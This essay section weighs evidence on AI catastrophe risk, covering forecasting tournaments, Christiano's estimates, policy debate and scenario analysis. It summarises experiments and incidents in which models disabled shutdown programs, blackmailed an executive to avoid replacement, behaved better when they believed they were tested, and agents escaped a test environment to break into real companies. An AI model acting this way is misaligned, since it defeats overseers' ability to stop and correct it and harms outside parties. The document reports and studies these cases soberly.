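One way to check specialists' forecasts is to compare them with those of people chosen for their accuracy. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median forecasts for all causes combined.

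| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | About 3% | 0.38% |

The superforecasters' figure for AI comes from a reader's comment under the announcement. The tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was about 800 million deaths, compared with one million in the MIT survey, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

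The groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much in four months, although the organisers paid participants for persuasive arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in spring 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

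By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

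Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, so the results don't establish that the experts were also right about extinction. Experts were further off on green technology, for example. They expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple program that extended existing trends.

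The participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-run risk. Anyone whose low risk estimate depended on slow AI progress now has a reason to raise it, but the results do not show by how much. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) identified this difficulty before the tournament began. Forecasters improve by finding out when they were wrong, and with extinction that information comes very late, if at all.

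### Christiano's 4%

Paul Christiano, whose call for a pause attracted attention in November 2026, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on training models with human feedback, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). On 9 September, the day he announced that he was joining OpenAI's board, he wrote that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three in a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026).

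Christiano thinks the second and third years are more dangerous than the first, since a constant risk of 4% a year would add up to about 11.5% over three years and his total is 15%. He argues that AI that fully automated AI research could, within six months, produce more progress in algorithms than the field has made in almost a decade. He also argues that developers train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to resist control and hide what they have done. He did not calculate his percentages from these claims. He says they communicate roughly how big he thinks the problem is and are not precise or stable.

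He gave larger figures in a lecture in Toronto in November. According to Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, he put the chance that within a year misaligned AI would prevent people from living normally at "maybe 20 percent". That figure includes disruption from collateral damage as well as takeover. He also compared the risk of takeover to a coin flip, but only if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

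A week later he said on a podcast that the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The headline's figure would mean that his estimate had more than doubled since September, but the remark is also compatible with 4%, which is proportionally closer to 10% (a factor of 2.5) than to 1% (a factor of 4). He may well have become more worried, since he mentioned METR's findings and hundreds of new mathematical results from AI.

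### Are the numbers worth anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor would discard all of these estimates, for reasons they gave in a 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because many similar houses have burned, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from a well-tested theory. Extinction by AI has no similar past cases and no such theory, so forecasters have only personal judgement to rely on. Nobody can check that judgement either, because forecasts of 1% and 0.01% both imply that extinction probably won't happen.

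The tournament's organisers found another reason for doubt when they surveyed the public. People gave answers about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when asked for a percentage. An institute employee said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee added that it was probably weaker among tournament participants, who were more used to thinking about such questions, but nobody had tested this.

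The usual reply is that governments have to decide anyway. An official who refuses to estimate the risk and leaves the rules unchanged is acting as though it were small. Numbers also make disagreements easier to see. Two people who both call a disaster "possible" may find that one means 20% and the other 0.12%.

This is a good reason to ask for estimates, but it doesn't make them accurate. The estimates show that many informed people consider the danger far from negligible, which is enough to justify research and inexpensive precautions. They are too rough for a calculation like Jones's to determine how much risk to accept for faster growth.

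### Testing today's models for tomorrow's faults

Researchers cannot test future systems, but they can look in current models for behaviour that would be dangerous in a stronger one. Two experiments from 2025 tested for precursors of a loss of control.

The first experiment tested whether models would interfere with being switched off. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, of the nonprofit Palisade Research, gave models access to a computer and a series of simple math problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would run a program that shut the computer down. Some models disabled or rewrote that program and kept working. In an early version of the experiment, OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions included an order to allow the shutdown, o3 still disabled or rewrote the program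 in 7 of 100.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models resisted shutdown because their instructions conflicted. The models were told to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. When the researchers added that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade then tried clearer instructions on more models. This generally reduced the interference, but some models still interfered, one of them in up to 97% of runs in some versions of the test.

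The experiment shows that a model may disable a shutdown program to finish a task, but not that it wants to survive. The reason hardly matters to an operator trying to stop an agent in an emergency. It matters more for predicting how future models will behave, because developers can fix confusion with better instructions, whereas a goal that conflicts with being switched off could become more dangerous as models improve.

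The second experiment tested whether models would harm the company they worked for. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in a fictional company and gave them control of its email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had different goals. It also read that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

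#### Did the models know it was a test?

Anthropic had designed the situation so that the model had almost no way to protect its goal except blackmail, whereas a real employee could have complained to a colleague or asked for more time. The emails also put the affair and the replacement side by side, as a thriller would, so a model trained on fiction might simply have continued the story. Anthropic said it knew of no case in which a model had behaved this way in real use.

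In another version, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. If it had merely been playing along with an obvious fiction, it should have blackmailed more often when it recognised the test. The result suggests that models behave better when they think they are being evaluated, so tests would understate the danger. But a model's statements about its situation are weak evidence of why it acted as it did, so the result is not conclusive.

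In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compare research on scheming in AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and read human motives into the animals' behaviour, and that people who study scheming risk doing the same. They want clearer hypotheses and proper control conditions. The shutdown dispute shows why, since adding one sentence to the instructions changed the result.

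Passing even a realistic test is limited evidence that a model is safe. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent runs, testers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of such runs. If customers run it a million times a day, it could still fail up to 3,000 times daily. The result also applies only to that model in those conditions, so it is weak evidence of how a more capable successor would behave.

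### The break-ins of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 partly addresses the objection that evidence of AI risk comes from artificial settings. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, but the companies they broke into were real. Nobody had asked the agents to leave the test environment, and Raj writes in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that agents entered outside systems without OpenAI's researchers knowing.

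The case confirmed that capable agents can break rules and harm outsiders to get a better score. Researchers had long predicted this because training rewards an agent for its results, and breaking a rule can be a quick way to get them. Christiano counts such incidents as evidence that the danger is no longer just theoretical. The incidents do not show that the agents wanted power for its own sake, but whether they did made little difference to the companies they broke into.

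People also stopped the agents' attack, and it did little damage even though some guardrails had been off. Supporters of ordinary controls can fairly cite this. But the agents had escaped the environment meant to contain them, and their developer noticed only afterwards. The case therefore supports better monitoring more clearly than it supports confidence or despair about systems that might resist being stopped.

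Incident reports alone can't reliably establish how often agents escape, because calculating that rate also requires knowing how many agents had the opportunity and how many escapes nobody noticed. A rise in reported cases might mean that agents have become more dangerous, that companies are using more of them or that people are looking harder.

People who agree on the facts may still disagree widely about the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that such an attack is three times as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that is not. Anyone who learns of the attack should then triple their odds of catastrophe. Someone who began at 20%, like the worried group in 2023, should move to about 43%, and someone who began at 0.12%, like the sceptics, to about 0.36%. The sceptic can still reasonably regard the danger as remote.

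### Earlier warnings

Past warnings about AI have a mixed record, which gives less reason to trust the current ones than if they had usually been right. The record is mixed partly because some warnings were about what a model could do and others were about what people would do with it.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the largest version, fearing that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could download the model from then on, so safeguards cannot explain why no disaster followed, and the reason is that GPT-2 was too weak to be very useful to a criminal.

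The kind of misuse OpenAI described occurred with later models, several years after the company expected it. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that covert influence campaigns linked to Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its systems, though with little apparent effect on the public. The harm it has documented is smaller than it feared. The delay did little damage, because it lasted nine months and the model had few urgent uses.

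#### Biology

The biological warnings are harder to judge. In April 2025 OpenAI said that two models, o3 and o4-mini, fell below its High level in biology but were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In May Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make dangerous weapons. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies acted as though a threshold had been reached without establishing that it had. This is sensible when a mistake could be fatal, but it means a company's announcement does not prove the danger.

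A laboratory trial that summer provided better evidence. Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. They attempted tasks that together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

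The result counts strongly against the fear that a mid-2025 model could turn a beginner into a competent virologist. Good answers to written questions had not produced good laboratory work. But only about nine people across both groups completed the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The lower end would mean that AI made success less likely, and the upper end would be a worrying amount of help.

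The trial also did not test what AI can do for a trained biologist, who already has the manual skills that most of the novices could not master. Developers had released better models by the time the results came out in early 2026. A careful trial takes months to run and analyse, so its results will often be about models that companies have already replaced.

#### Cyberattack

Warnings about cyberattacks have a stronger record than those about biology. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in this field, again as a precaution. In September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*. By then, the break-ins had shown that AI agents could penetrate real companies, and no laboratory trial has shown as much for biology. The break-ins had not caused severe harm by OpenAI's definition.

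Partly for practical reasons, evidence about biological attacks will probably remain less direct than evidence about cyberattacks, even if the danger is just as great. An AI agent can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish on a computer, and the victim's records may show how it was done. A biological attack needs materials and skilled people, and nobody can ethically carry out a complete one as a test.

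### How much proof should a government require?

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that AI policy should be based on evidence and should also help produce it. They do not treat missing evidence as an excuse for inaction. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who look for flaws.

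Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, who compared calls for more proof with the tactics of the tobacco industry, would support most of these measures, but they object to what happens while the evidence is missing. They argue that the available evidence is a biased sample of the risks, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers find it easier to study harms that have precedents and can be measured. There are records of wrongful arrests but none of a future loss of control, so a government that waits for equally good evidence about both will systematically favour action on wrongful arrests.

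That argument is right about the bias, but it can't show how large an unmeasured risk is. Someone could use it to support almost any frightening claim, including a false one. The opposite rule, requiring developers to prove a system safe, has a similar problem because no number of successful tests can rule out a fault that appears only in a more capable system or outside the test.

It makes more sense to require stronger evidence for measures that do more damage if they are wrong. A duty to report incidents imposes little burden and a legislature can repeal it, so it requires little proof that catastrophe is likely, while a worldwide halt requires much more. By this standard, the laboratory trial is no reason to stop screening orders for synthetic DNA, and the MIT survey cannot justify a halt by itself.

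### Writing the disasters down in advance

All these methods work best when someone already knows which harm to look for. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes identifying those harms as the hardest part of assessing frontier AI. The paper contrasts this with testing a new drug. Doctors may not know how often the drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and can count the cases. With AI, analysts cannot list all the harms to which they might assign probabilities. The paper also describes a "Lucretius problem", the tendency to expect only the kinds of disaster that have happened before.

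American terrorism insurance offers a possible model. The government gives insurers detailed accounts of attacks that have never happened and asks what they would cost. In one, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning and spreads radioactive caesium. The account specifies the amount of explosive, the speed and direction of the wind and the districts downwind. An insurer can compare these details with its policies to estimate its losses in property, business and workers' medical care.

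Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for AI in three steps. One team writes detailed scenarios of catastrophe, including the causes and the points at which someone might have intervened. Insurance underwriters estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers then combine the results. The teams repeat the process to imagine more of the possible disasters before any of them happen.

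Suppose, with invented numbers, that the underwriters consider three scenarios. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid has a 2% chance each year and would cost $50 billion. The failure of a payments network has a 0.5% chance and would cost $200 billion. An engineered epidemic has a 0.01% chance and would cost $20 trillion. The expected losses are $1 billion, $1 billion and $2 billion a year, or $4 billion in total, and an analyst who used only the historical record would count none of them.

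The example also shows the method's weakness, which is that the least certain estimate has the greatest effect. If the underwriters are wrong by a factor of ten about the epidemic, the total could be $22 billion or $2.2 billion, and they have no past claims on which to base that estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to probabilities applies here too, although estimating one step in a detailed scenario is easier than estimating the overall chance of extinction.

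Detail can also mislead, because a vivid story feels more likely than a vague one even though each added condition makes it less likely. If a scenario needs five things to go wrong and each has a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has about a 3% chance. Carpenter and colleagues therefore want the underwriters to work independently of the writers. They expect this to restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because a frightening story is much less convincing if an underwriter finds an implausible step in it.

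They accept that no process can remove the deepest uncertainty. Imagining new dangers is hard even for people who try, as OpenAI's contest for overlooked risks showed.
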